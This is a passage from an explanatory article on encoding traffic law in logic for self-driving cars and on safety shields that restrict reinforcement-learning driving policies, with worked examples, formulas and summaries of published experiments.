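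The paper sets b to 10 metres per second squared, c to 10.5 and t to 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or 11.1 metres. Rule 126 of The Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, which is 60 metres at that speed. The recommended gap is at least twice as long in the wet and up to ten times as long on ice.

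If rain halves the braking of both cars, the formula gives 13.3 metres, hardly more than before. But if the ego vehicle has worn tyres and can brake at only 5 m/s² while the car in front manages 7 m/s², the safe distance rises to 34.7 metres. The result depends on the ego vehicle's grip relative to the other car's, which no camera can measure. Westhofen and colleagues found the same dependence on tyres, road surface and temperature, and settled for a partial definition of stopping distance.

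A programmer can pick cautious values, but the rule then classifies more ordinary driving as dangerous. A reaction time of one second, for example, increases the 11.1 metres to 32.1. Esterle and colleagues used one second and found many more violations in recorded traffic than an earlier study had, a difference they attributed to the reaction time.

### Conditions that extend over time

The Horn clauses above describe one instant. A stop sign rule must check that the car stopped before crossing the line, which requires a record of the last few seconds. Temporal logic handles this with operators such as G ("always"), F ("at some point in the future") and O ("at least once in the past"). *Linear temporal logic* can express order but not duration. *Metric temporal logic* adds time limits, so G[0,3] means "for the next three seconds".

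Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, write the German stop-sign rule roughly like this:

```
G( passes_stop_line and at_stop_sign and no_working_traffic_light
   implies O( G[0,3]( stop_line_in_front and standstill ) ) )
```

Before the car passes the line at a stop sign, it must have stood still for three seconds with the line in front of it. The three-second duration is a design choice, as are the limits for standing still (0.1 metres per second) and for being at the line (within one metre).

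A formula like this can be used to judge a drive, but it doesn't specify when a car has to act. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, by Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), gives an example. The ego vehicle is overtaking a long truck and must be back in the right lane when it reaches a no-overtaking sign. It obeys the rule until it reaches the sign, but it may have no room to pull in by the time the sign falls within its planning horizon. A car that plans two seconds ahead cannot prevent a violation that is 2.1 seconds away. Huang and colleagues train a network to predict such violations rather than writing that foresight into the rule.

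### Other people's intentions

At a junction, The Highway Code tells drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing or "waiting to cross" the road the driver is turning into. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb looking at his phone, whether he is waiting to cross depends on his plans, and his position and speed are only evidence of those plans.

Temporal logic can hide this problem. One of the interstate rules of Maierhofer and colleagues forbids the ego vehicle from moving into the rightmost lane if a vehicle on the slip road ahead is about to join. The formula expresses "about to join" as F(on_main_carriageway), meaning the vehicle will be on the motorway at some later point. A program can check this in a recording by looking ahead, but a car on the road has to forecast it, so how well the rule works depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

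The intersection rules define endangering another driver partly by whether that driver brakes. If the other car is less than 15 metres behind the ego vehicle along its path and slows by at least one metre per second squared, the ego vehicle counts as the cause, even if the driver braked for something else, such as a cat.

### Rules that conflict

Two rules can each be clear and still contradict each other. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way over traffic that is joining. But where a lane ends, drivers must let cars from that lane merge alternately. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not make the second rule an exception to the first. Merging drivers also may not force their way in, and courts often split the blame when there is a crash. Writing the rules in logic can expose this gap, but someone still has to decide how the car should behave.

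Conflicts are easy to miss in a long list of rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks attached, and running several together to see where they clash. That could reveal conflicts before the rules are used in a car.

### Hidden road users and raw sensor data

The intersection rules of Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff assume that the ego vehicle has an unobstructed view and that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. These assumptions leave out a large part of city driving. The crosswalk scene from the first section violates both, because the van blocks the view and the danger is a pedestrian.

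Rule 126 of The Highway Code tells drivers to travel at a speed that lets them stop "within the distance you can see to be clear". A program can apply this rule without guessing whether someone is behind a van, but it has to use the distance to the nearest hidden place from which someone could step out. The camera may see 100 metres of empty lane beyond the van, so a literal reading of the rule gives no reason to slow down. If the nearest hidden place is 8 metres ahead, a car with a one-second reaction time and braking of 7 metres per second squared should travel at no more than 5.7 metres per second, or about 13 mph.

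Cars can also share what they detect. In *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving*, Saz, Xu and Fekri (2026) wrote 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook in first-order logic and tested them in CARLA. Each car sent a few facts to a roadside computer, which applied the rules and sent back warnings. In ten scenarios, there were no collisions when the cars sent the facts most relevant to the rules. When the facts were selected uniformly, under the same limit on message size, there were 16 collisions, at least one in every scenario.

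That experiment leaves out the step of turning sensor data into facts. To keep perception errors out of the test, Saz and colleagues use an interface that describes each car's view in words. On a real road, someone has to connect the predicate to pixels or laser returns. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) describes the gap between measured positions and speeds and legal ideas such as a safe distance. It defines each term in numbers and uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to generate code that matches the definition. This rules out one kind of programming error, but it can't show that the definition matches the law or that the measurements are right.

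Even a basic term like "vehicle" can be interpreted in different ways. Westhofen and colleagues imagine a lawyer who writes a rule that is meant to cover trams, but the engineer trains the vision software on pictures of wheeled road vehicles, so the car misbehaves around trams. In the interstate rules, a vehicle is in every lane that its outline touches. A truck with one wheel over the line is therefore in two lanes, and cars behind it in both lanes have to keep their distance. This definition may be the cautious choice, but the law doesn't specify it.

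### How much traffic law have people encoded?

None of these studies encodes a whole traffic code. The largest rule sets cover a hundred or more rules, and those tested on human driving cover far fewer.

| Study | Source of the rules | Rules | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues, interstates | German law, court rulings, Vienna Convention | 9 | over 2,500 recorded vehicles |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, intersections | German law and court rulings | 5 | recorded and simulated traffic, over 2,000 road users |
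| Esterle and colleagues | German law and court rulings | 6 | recorded merging traffic in Germany and China |
| Westhofen and colleagues | German law, motorway driving | 111 | simulated drives for 26 rules |
| Saz and colleagues | California Driver Handbook | 152 | ten CARLA scenarios |

Westhofen and colleagues give the best idea of the effort involved. They found more than 160 relevant rules and needed over 600 terms to write 111 of them. Only 62% of the 111, or about 69 rules, have complete definitions. The rest depend on terms that the team could define only in part or not at all, and about half of those terms are vague legal concepts. These rules are for motorways, which have no crosswalks or oncoming traffic.

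Human drivers often broke the interstate rules. In clips a few seconds long, 62.9% of vehicles kept a safe distance by a standard like the 11-metre one above, and 77.9% kept to the speed limits. Only 36.6% obeyed all eight rules tested together. These percentages imply that at most about 2% of the vehicles broke more than one rule, so very few drivers both followed too closely and sped. That makes sense, because a driver stuck behind another vehicle has less chance to speed.

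High scores in such tests can be misleading because a rule of the form "if A, then B" counts as satisfied whenever A is false. Three of the interstate rules had 100% compliance because the situations they cover, such as forming an emergency lane, never came up. About 90% of vehicles at the recorded intersections complied with the stop-sign rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign. Those that did often rolled through slowly or stopped past the line, so their compliance rate must have been much lower. Esterle and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the moments when a rule applies. Measured that way, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind.

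None of these tests shows whether a list of rules is complete. Esterle and colleagues leave out breakdowns and poor visibility, for example, and the intersection rules leave out congestion. A missing prohibition is hard to notice because the program allows the unsafe action just as it allows a safe one. A later section describes an experiment in which removing a few rules led to collisions.

The list also goes out of date. The Highway Code's *Updates* record changes in September 2023, when the default limit in built-up parts of Wales changed from 30 mph, and again in April and October 2025. A carmaker also cannot reuse the rules abroad without checking them. The Queensland Government forbids crossing a double continuous centre line except to pass a bicycle rider safely, so the horse clause in the translation of Rule 129 would be wrong there.

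### Ranking rules and scoring them by degree

Ranking the rules is one way to handle conflicts and exceptions. A *rulebook* lists rules in order of priority, and the car may break a lower rule if that is the only way to keep a higher one. Most people would likewise cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) traces related ideas to deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, in which early researchers treated laws as duties that a driver could sometimes break with good reason. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes an encoding of Queensland's overtaking rules that uses priority to handle both exceptions and conflicts.

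Ranking works well where the law already supplies the order, as German law does for priority at intersections. The intersection rules give each traffic sign a number for each direction of travel. A stop sign gets 1, a give-way sign gets 2, the absence of a sign gets 3, and going straight on a priority road gets 5. The car with the higher number goes first.

Where the law doesn't specify which rule takes priority, whoever writes the list has the difficult task of ranking them. Huang and colleagues rank safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the ban on passing on the right third. Taken strictly, this order means that a car half a metre short of its safe distance should pull out of the right lane despite a no-overtaking sign if that would restore the gap, which no sensible driver would do. A strict ranking counts even a tiny breach of a higher rule as worse than a plain breach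 of a lower one.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Qin (2023) built a rulebook into the reward used to train a car in CARLA, for situations where the car must briefly break a rule. The car did better than one trained without the rulebook. But Qin was unsure how well the method would work with more rules, and set some of the reward's coefficients by hand. This turned the rulebook's priorities back into weights, a problem covered in the later section on rewards.

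A *defeasible* rule holds by default until a more specific rule overrides it, so a programmer can add an exception without rewriting the original. This would make the German rule on passing on the right easier to maintain. It doesn't help with exceptions that nobody has thought of, and the word "generally" allows an unlimited number of those.

Another approach lets a rule be true to a degree. Huang and colleagues use *signal temporal logic*, which works on continuous measurements and gives each rule a *robustness*, a number that is positive when the car satisfies the rule and negative when it breaks it. If a car's gap exceeds the safe distance by 8 metres, then by 3, then falls 2 metres short, the robustness of "always keep a safe distance" is −2, the worst value over the drive. The robustness of two rules joined by "and" is the smaller of their two values.

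Scoring a predicate by its margin instead of as true or false softens sharp thresholds, and a learning algorithm can learn more from "2 metres short" than from "false". But when a rule combines predicates by taking the smallest margin, the result depends on the choice of units. If a car has 2 metres to spare on distance and 1 metre per second to spare on speed, speed decides the result. In kilometres per hour, the same speed margin is 3.6, so distance decides. The designer therefore has to choose how many metres are worth one metre per second, a kind of trade-off that written rules were supposed to avoid.

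Degrees of truth also require a measurable quantity. A program can measure how far a car is from a line, but "necessary" in Rule 129 has no obvious scale. A degree of truth also differs from a probability, because a car may break a rule only slightly even when the probability that it broke the rule is 1. The section on uncertain perception covers probabilities.

### Learning rules from drivers

A programmer could infer a rule from the behavior of people who follow it instead of writing it by hand. Baert, Leroux and Simoens tested this on a simple navigation task in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (2023). They reasoned that if a shortcut would help but no expert ever takes it, something probably forbids it.

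One network first learned to recognise the places that expert agents visit. A second agent, trained with reinforcement learning, was given the goal but not the constraint, and it took the shortcut. Places that this agent visited but the first network did not recognise became examples of forbidden ground. A third network learned to separate these from the permitted places, and a logical rule could be read from its structure. The region defined by that rule overlapped the true forbidden region with a score of 0.86, where 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match.

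That is a good result for a task with only two coordinates, but the method has trouble when some experts violate the constraint. When 10% of the demonstrations came from agents that ignored it, one boundary of the learned region was at 6.2. The boundary moved to 4.4 at 20% and to 13.8 at 30%. Baert and colleagues say their method is robust to violations, which seems true only when violations are few. Yet on German motorways, 37% of vehicles broke the safe-distance rule, as Maierhofer and colleagues defined it, within a few seconds of driving.

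The method also assumes that whatever drivers avoid is forbidden, although they also avoid potholes and roads with slow traffic. It can only find a rule if the demonstrations include situations where breaking it would benefit the driver, so it would learn little about rare hazards, where a written rule would be most useful. Baert and colleagues leave real traffic to future work. For now, learned rules are probably more useful as suggestions for a person writing the rules than as a replacement for that person.

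### Translating the law with language models

A language model can write a formula from a sentence in seconds, which would help with 160 rules and 600 terms. The errors tend to be small and serious. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, show three made by LLaMA 3, an open language model, in a version with eight billion parameters that they had trained for this task:

- A requirement said that a signal "remains" below a limit for a period. The model wrote F, "at some point", where it should have written G, "always". The same mistake in a rule about red lights would let a car stop for an instant and then drive on.
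- A rule told a vehicle to brake if the rear radar detected an obstacle and the car was in reverse. The model dropped the condition about reverse gear, so the car would also brake when another driver came up behind it in a queue.
- A temperature had to rise above 30 degrees at some time between two and four hours. The model added a clause that kept it above 30 for the whole of that period. Fang and colleagues call this redundancy, but it changes the requirement.

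The RESTL system trains the model further with PPO, the algorithm from the first section. It rewards a formula for containing the right basic statements, matching the original sentence when turned back into words, having about the right length, and overlapping with a reference formula. RESTL beat earlier methods on two datasets in both automatic scores and human judgments.

The rewards may still miss the worst kind of error. If the model writes F instead of G, the formula has the same basic statements and length as the reference and differs from it by one character. Only the comparison with the original sentence has much chance of catching the error, and it measures how similar the sentences are, not whether they mean the same thing. So a person who understands both the traffic rule and the logic has to read every formula before a car relies on it.

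The examples from Fang and colleagues are also much easier to formalize than traffic law, because they are engineering requirements that name their signals and give their time limits. When translating Rule 129, a language model could get every "and" and "or" right and still leave `necessary(X)` undefined. It could also fill in a plausible number of seconds to wait behind the van, which might be worse because a reader could mistake that number for the law.

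## How does a shield stop a learning car from taking an unsafe action?

A shield can enforce a written safety rule at every step, even while the car explores at random. But a car can obey a rule until it is too late to avoid breaking it, as in the example of the no-overtaking sign. The shield therefore has to block the earlier action that would make the violation unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to find that action by treating traffic as a game.

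### The safety game

Their method does most of its work before the car drives:

1. An engineer writes a *safety specification* in temporal logic, such as "the ego vehicle never touches another car". Any violation must show up within a finite time. "The car reaches its destination" does not qualify, because a car that has not arrived yet might still do so.
2. The engineer also writes a simplified model of the surroundings, called an *abstraction*. It can leave out whatever doesn't matter for the specification, such as the colour of the other cars, but it must include every relevant move that real traffic could make.
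3. A program combines the two into a game. One player chooses the car's actions. The other chooses what everything else does, and wins by causing a violation.
4. The program solves the game backwards. It starts with a list of the states that violate the specification. It then adds every state in which each of the car's actions could lead to a state already on the list, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. The states that never make the list form the *winning region*. From there the car can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the other player does.

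On the road, the shield only has to look up the current state s and apply one test:

```
allowed(s) = { a : every state that could follow action a is in the winning region }
```

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a car behind such a shield never violates the specification, as long as the surroundings behave as the model permits. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if traffic that fits the model could then lead to a violation whatever the car did next.

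### Two cars at a crossing

A small example illustrates the backward search. The ego vehicle's road is divided into cells. Cells 3, 2 and 1 lead up to the crossing, which occupies cells 0 and −1. The ego vehicle travels at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step it changes its speed by at most one, then moves at the new speed. Another car approaches on the cross street. In each step it waits or moves one cell closer, and it can stop in the crossing for any number of steps. A collision is any state with both cars in the crossing.

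The search starts with the collisions and finds three more lost states:

- The ego vehicle is in cell 1 at speed 2, and the other car is one cell from the crossing. If the ego vehicle slows down it ends up in cell 0, and if it keeps its speed it ends up in cell −1. The other car can enter at the same moment in both cases.
- The ego vehicle is in cell 1 at speed 2, and the other car is already in the crossing and may stay there.
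- The ego vehicle has stopped in cell 0, and the other car is one cell away. The ego vehicle can get no further than cell −1 before the other car enters.

Another round of the search adds nothing, so every other state is in the winning region.

If the ego vehicle is in cell 3 at speed 2 and the other car is two cells from the crossing, keeping that speed takes the ego vehicle to cell 1, and the other car may then be one cell away. This is the first lost state, so the shield blocks the action, although no collision could happen until a step later. The shield allows slowing to speed 1, because that takes the ego vehicle to cell 2, where it can still stop. If the other car is three cells away instead, the shield allows both actions, because the ego vehicle can be clear of the crossing by the time the other car enters.

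Sometimes the safe action is to accelerate rather than brake. If the ego vehicle has stopped in cell 0 and the other car is two cells away, staying put leads to the third lost state, so the shield allows only acceleration.

### Before or after the policy

A *preemptive* shield, also called *action masking*, gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the policy chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. The policy can also rank the actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one.

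Alshiekh and colleagues tried both kinds of shield on a toy car that drives around a block in a flat image of 480 by 480 pixels. A DQN chose among eight headings, and the shield received only a signal showing which walls were within 60 pixels. Each shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. There was no other traffic, which made the model very easy to write for a driving task. In a separate test with a robot on a grid, large penalties for unsafe moves were not a substitute for blocking them, because the unshielded learner that received the penalties never reached the reward of the shielded one.

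### Lane changes on a German motorway

DRLSL, short for deep reinforcement learning with symbolic logics, is the motorway system from the first section. Sharifi and colleagues found it hard to reproduce recorded traffic in CARLA, so they wrote their own two-dimensional simulator and filled it with vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The policy's three actions are keeping the lane, changing left and changing right. Hand-written rules control the speed.

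Each step works like this:

1. The simulator sends a Prolog program one fact per vehicle, with its lane, position, size and speed.
2. Rules divide the area around the ego vehicle into eight sections, such as front and back left, and derive which of them are busy.
3. Further rules derive the safe actions. A change to the left requires a lane on that side and no vehicle in the left sections. Keeping the lane is always on the list.
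4. Prolog's `findall` command collects these actions into the *safe action set*.
5. The DQN chooses an action from this set.
6. A controller steers toward the centre of the chosen lane, and the network learns from the reward.

This method masks actions without solving a game. Its rules describe where vehicles are now, and it does no backward search to check what could happen next. For example, a fast car still beyond the radar's range does not make the left lane count as busy.

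The car is always allowed to keep its lane because Sharifi and colleagues rely on the speed rules to avoid the car in front. When the gap D falls below a critical distance, those rules set the deceleration to v²/(2D), treating the car in front as stationary. At 30 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, that is 22.5 metres per second squared, more than twice the strongest braking in the safe-distance formula of the previous section. If another driver cuts in that close and then brakes hard, keeping the lane may not be safe.

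In 1,500 training drives, the shielded agent never lost points for a collision or for leaving the road. Its reward levelled off after about 500 drives. An ordinary DQN took about 970 and remained unstable. The DQN lost an average of 60.1 points per drive for leaving the road and 10.65 for collisions. Since the penalty for leaving the road is at most 100 points and the drive then ends, the DQN must have left the road on at least 60% of its drives.

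That makes the comparison less impressive than it looks. A rule against changing into a lane that doesn't exist requires no reasoning about traffic, and a programmer could add it to any DQN. Sharifi and colleagues did not test a DQN with that rule alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the rules about other vehicles contributed. The journal version, *Toward Safe Autonomous Highway Driving Policies using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2026), claims better generalisation to new highway scenarios, while the 2023 version claimed it for new driving scenarios in general.

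### Driving without the shield

A policy trained behind a shield may still choose unsafe actions. Suppose a policy proposes driving into a wall, a post-posed shield turns the car instead, and the turn earns five points. If the learning algorithm credits those points to the proposal, training does not discourage the policy from proposing the wall again. The algorithm can penalize the proposal instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, with or without the penalty.

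With action masking, the policy never tries a blocked action and so never learns how bad it is. The published DRLSL algorithm also updates its estimates using the highest value among all three next actions, including any that the rules would block. No experience directly corrects the values of blocked actions, so an error in them can persist and distort the estimates for other states.

Sharifi and colleagues tested their trained agents with the safety module removed. The speed rules must have stayed on, since the policy doesn't control speed. The table gives totals for 50 drives in the original direction and 50 in the opposite direction, except for the last row, which gives the average number of time steps per drive.

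| | DQN, original | DRLSL, original | DQN, opposite | DRLSL, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 14 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Drives off the road | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Lane changes | 204 | 43 | 115 | 38 |
| Time steps | 657 | 592 | 684 | 603 |

The policy clearly kept much of what it learned while training with the rules. The DQN's five collisions in the opposite direction understate its tendency to collide, because 33 of its drives had already ended off the road. If each drive ended at the first failure, as in training, five of the other 17 drives ended in a collision, about the same share as in the original direction.

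Sharifi and colleagues attribute most of the DRLSL agent's five collisions to the recorded vehicles, which cannot react to the agent's car because it was absent when they were recorded. This is hard to reconcile with the training results. Three unavoidable collisions in 100 drives would correspond to about 45 in 1,500, but there were none in training. Although the test traffic was different, removing the rules probably caused at least some of the collisions.

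### Shields with old information in CARLA

The motorway simulator reports every position instantly, but a real car needs time to sense and compute, and other road users keep moving in the meantime. Suppose the shield at the crossing last received the other car's position one step ago, when that car was three cells away. The car may now be only two cells away, so the shield has to stop the ego vehicle from keeping its speed, though it would allow this if the three-cell reading were current.

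*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields that handle delayed observations and tests them in CARLA. Each shield computes every state that traffic could have reached since the last observation, given the ego vehicle's own actions since then, and allows only actions that are safe in all of those states. The shielded driver was CARLA's standard automated driver, modified to drive recklessly, rather than a learned policy, so the experiments test the shield's protection but not its effect on learning.

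In the first scenario, two cars approach an intersection without signals. The model records each car's distance from the intersection in steps of 2 metres up to 100, and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second up to 20. That gives about 1.1 million combinations. In each half-second time step, each car can accelerate, brake or coast. The grid only approximates CARLA's physics, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues made it pessimistic by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking.

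They tested delays of up to three steps, or 1.5 seconds, in which a car at top speed covers 30 metres. The shield prevented a collision in every situation they tried. Without a delay, the ego vehicle braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, the vehicle braked earlier, and the shield often switched on and off because it kept responding to a possible worst case that did not happen.

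In the second scenario, pedestrians at a crosswalk can move one metre in any direction per step. The shield again started braking earlier as the delay grew, and the car never violated the specification.

With delay, a shield also needs more computation and restricts the driver more. Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured the restriction outside CARLA, in a grid world where a robot collects treasure while a child chases it. In the table, the 1.5 seconds for the car scenario comes from Cano Córdoba's later doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). The grid-world rows are averages over games of 2,000 steps.

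| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the shield, car scenario (seconds) | 1.5 | 13 | 48 | 167 |
| Computing the shield, pedestrian scenario (seconds) | 0.8 | 9 | 34 | 119 |
| Treasure collected in the grid world | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions in the grid world | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

A delay of three steps reduced the treasure the robot collected by 37%. The loss on a road could be different, since it depends on how often other road users come close. The thesis also tests a preemptive version of the shield, which lets the robot choose among the safe moves. With this version, the robot collected more treasure at every delay, with 50.1 at no delay and 30.2 at three steps, but the shield intervened more often.

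### Emergency braking and rule-based control

Some shields use a formula instead of a game to detect danger, and always respond by braking. Zhang, Kacem and colleagues, in *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, trained a DQN with this kind of shield in CARLA, while a second simulator, SUMO, controlled the other traffic. The car had to cross an intersection where drivers give way to traffic from the right. It could brake, creep at 1 metre per second or drive at 5. When a checker based on responsibility-sensitive safety, a published set of formulas for safe distances, detected danger, it replaced any other action with braking.

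All four agents in the table received a reward for giving way. Three also trained with the checker, which could override actions, penalize each unsafe step, or do both. Each agent drove 2,000 test episodes.

| Use of the checker | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Failures to give way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 2.9 | 9.6 |
| Penalty only | 88.2 | 11.7 | 28.2 |
| Override only | 96.4 | 0 | 4.5 |
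| Override and penalty | 98.6 | 0 | 2.6 |

The penalty alone made the car more dangerous. Once it had crossed the stop line, it hurried on to escape the penalty instead of waiting for the other vehicle. Overriding actions eliminated collisions, but 3.6% of the drives then ran out of time, so slightly fewer succeeded than with no checker. Combining overrides with the penalty reduced the time-outs to 1.4%. This is good evidence for overriding actions at this intersection, but all the other vehicles in the tests obeyed the priority rule.

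In *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024) dealt with road users that the car cannot see. They wrote their own simulator, PyAD-RL, because CARLA takes a lot of computing power and SUMO lacked features they needed, such as calculating what a driver can see. Where a building blocks the view of an intersection, their system assumes there is a stationary vehicle at the edge of the hidden area. The shield brakes at 7 metres per second squared if another vehicle has priority and the car is close to the last point where it could still stop. The reward penalises relying on the shield, to encourage the policy to slow down by itself.

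Haritz and colleagues compared drivers by collisions relative to average speed. A conventional rule-based driver scored 5.0, and one designed for blocked views scored 2.43. The two learned policies scored 0.10 and 0.05, but the shield seems to account for most of that improvement. A driver that simply accelerated to 50 kilometres per hour, with the same shield to stop it, scored 0.13 and was about 15% faster than the better of the two learned policies. They report no test of the learned policies with the shield off, so it isn't clear whether the penalty made those policies safer on their own.

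Rules can also take over from the learned policy in critical situations. Albilani and Bouzeghoub (2023) use this approach in *Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe Urban Driving*, which splits the driving task into two levels. The upper level learns high-level decisions, while rules based on expert demonstrations guide the lower level that carries them out. They wrote these rules in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming that searches for sets of conclusions consistent with all the rules.

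Their car drove in CARLA with a single forward camera, location data and route points. It performed better than other hierarchical learners on NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark that counts any serious collision as a failed trip. This result supports adding rules to this kind of learner. But such a takeover isn't based on a winning region, so its safety depends on recognising a critical situation early enough, the problem the safety game was meant to solve.

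### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that a shield keeps the car safe holds only while traffic behaves as the model allows. If traffic makes a move that the model excludes, the method of Alshiekh and colleagues counts this as a win for the car, because no shield can plan for moves missing from its model. From that point on, the proof no longer guarantees safety. According to Cano Córdoba, the behaviour of the CARLA shields in such cases is undefined.

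Such moves are plausible. The pedestrian model has a top speed of 2 metres per second, so with a delay of 1.5 seconds, the shield accounts for at most 3 metres of movement since the last observation. A child running at 4 metres per second would have covered 6 metres in that time.

A shield also enforces the specification exactly as written. Under the pedestrian specification, a state is unsafe only if the car is going faster than 2 metres per second, so a car that hits someone at walking pace satisfies it. The published definition of a collision at the intersection is that both cars are equally far from the crossing. Taken literally, that includes two cars on different streets, each 50 metres away. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but a program that solves the game would still apply it.

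At least one action is always allowed inside the winning region. A car can still have no allowed action if it starts outside the region or if the model is slightly wrong. This occasionally happened in the pedestrian tests because the grid rounds off positions and speeds. The car did not violate the specification in those cases, but the proof no longer guaranteed that. A finer grid would make this rarer, but halving the steps for distance and speed in the two-car model would create about 15 times as many states.

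An engineer also has to decide what the car should do when no action is safe. Hard braking would be wrong for the car that has stopped in the crossing, even though it is the obvious choice. The trigger that Haritz and colleagues published turns off once the car can no longer stop in time, which leaves the decision to the learned policy.

Making the model more pessimistic reduces these failures but makes the car more cautious. A model in which pedestrians can run at 4 metres per second would account for the running child, but the car would also brake earlier for everyone standing at the kerb. For this reason, Cano Córdoba doubts that deterministic shields are viable, and the thesis then tests shields that use probabilities.

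A shield with a perfect model can still fail if it receives the wrong facts. In the first section's crosswalk scene, for example, the van hides Ben from the camera. The shield would protect Ben if it assumed that someone is behind every parked van, just as Haritz and colleagues assume that there are vehicles behind buildings, but the car would then have to slow down for every van near a crosswalk.

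## What can a shield do when the car is unsure what it sees?

A deterministic shield needs facts that are either true or false, but a neural detector outputs probabilities. Suppose the camera picks up a shape beside the parked van, and the detector reports a pedestrian on the crosswalk with probability 0.3. The shield has to round that to true or false. With a cutoff of 0.5, it treats the crosswalk as empty and lets the car accelerate. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 makes the car brake, although seven out of ten such shapes are not pedestrians.

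Rounding also discards low probabilities that together make a pedestrian likely. If a detector gives three separate shapes a 0.3 probability each of being a pedestrian, all three round to "no pedestrian". But if they are independent, the chance that at least one is a pedestrian is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A shield could avoid rounding by blocking every action that carries any risk, but detectors rarely output exactly zero, so the car would hardly ever move.

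### From a logic program to a safer policy

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, carry the detector's probability through the rules instead of rounding it. They write the rules in ProbLog, a relative of Prolog in which facts and rules can have probabilities. Here is a small program for the crosswalk, with invented numbers:

```
0.6::act(keep); 0.3::act(accelerate); 0.1::act(brake).
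0.3::pedestrian.
0.5::harm :- pedestrian, act(keep).
0.9::harm :- pedestrian, act(accelerate).
safe :- not(harm).
```

The first line holds the policy network's output, and the second holds the detector's. If a pedestrian is present, the probability of harm is 0.9 for accelerating, 0.5 for keeping speed, and 0 for braking.

ProbLog considers every combination of true and false facts, each called a *possible world*. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its facts, and P(safe) is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which `safe` holds. If the car accelerates, it is safe when there is no pedestrian (0.7) or when there is one who escapes harm (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03), so P(safe | accelerate) is 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.85 for keeping speed and 1 for braking.

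The shield then applies Bayes' rule. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the shielded policy π⁺ is the same choice conditioned on the action being safe:

```
π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

P(safe | s) = sum over all actions of π(a|s) · P(safe | s, a)
```

The denominator is the average safety of the original policy. Actions safer than this average become more likely, and less safe actions become less likely. The table shows the result for two detector reports.

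| Action | Original policy | P(safe), report 0.3 | Shielded, report 0.3 | P(safe), report 0.95 | Shielded, report 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.615 | 0.525 | 0.687 |
| Accelerate | 0.300 | 0.730 | 0.264 | 0.145 | 0.095 |
| Brake | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.121 | 1.000 | 0.218 |

When the probability of a pedestrian is 0.3, the shield reduces the risk of harm from 17.1% to 16.4%. At 0.95, it reduces the risk from 54% to 41%, but the car still brakes only about 22% of the time. The shield also makes the car more likely to keep its speed, because doing so is safer than the policy's average action. If the car were certain there was a pedestrian, it would still brake only 23% of the time.

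This shield therefore lowers risk without guaranteeing safety. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, according to the program's own probabilities. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this result concerns expected safety, so individual steps can still be unsafe.

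Because the formula multiplies the policy's probabilities, the outcome depends heavily on the policy. If the policy assigns 0.9 to braking, 0.08 to keeping speed and 0.02 to accelerating, the shield raises braking to 0.95. If the policy assigns zero to braking, the shield can't make the car brake, so most of the improvement has to come from training.

### Training through the shield

The shielded probabilities are computed with sums, products and a division, so they change smoothly with the network's output. ProbLog compiles the rules into a circuit of these operations, and the training algorithm can follow the gradient back through it to the network's weights. A shield that rejects an action and makes the policy pick again has no such gradient. The training algorithm then updates the original policy as if that policy had chosen the accepted action without the shield, which can lead to a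 worse policy even when all the facts are correct.

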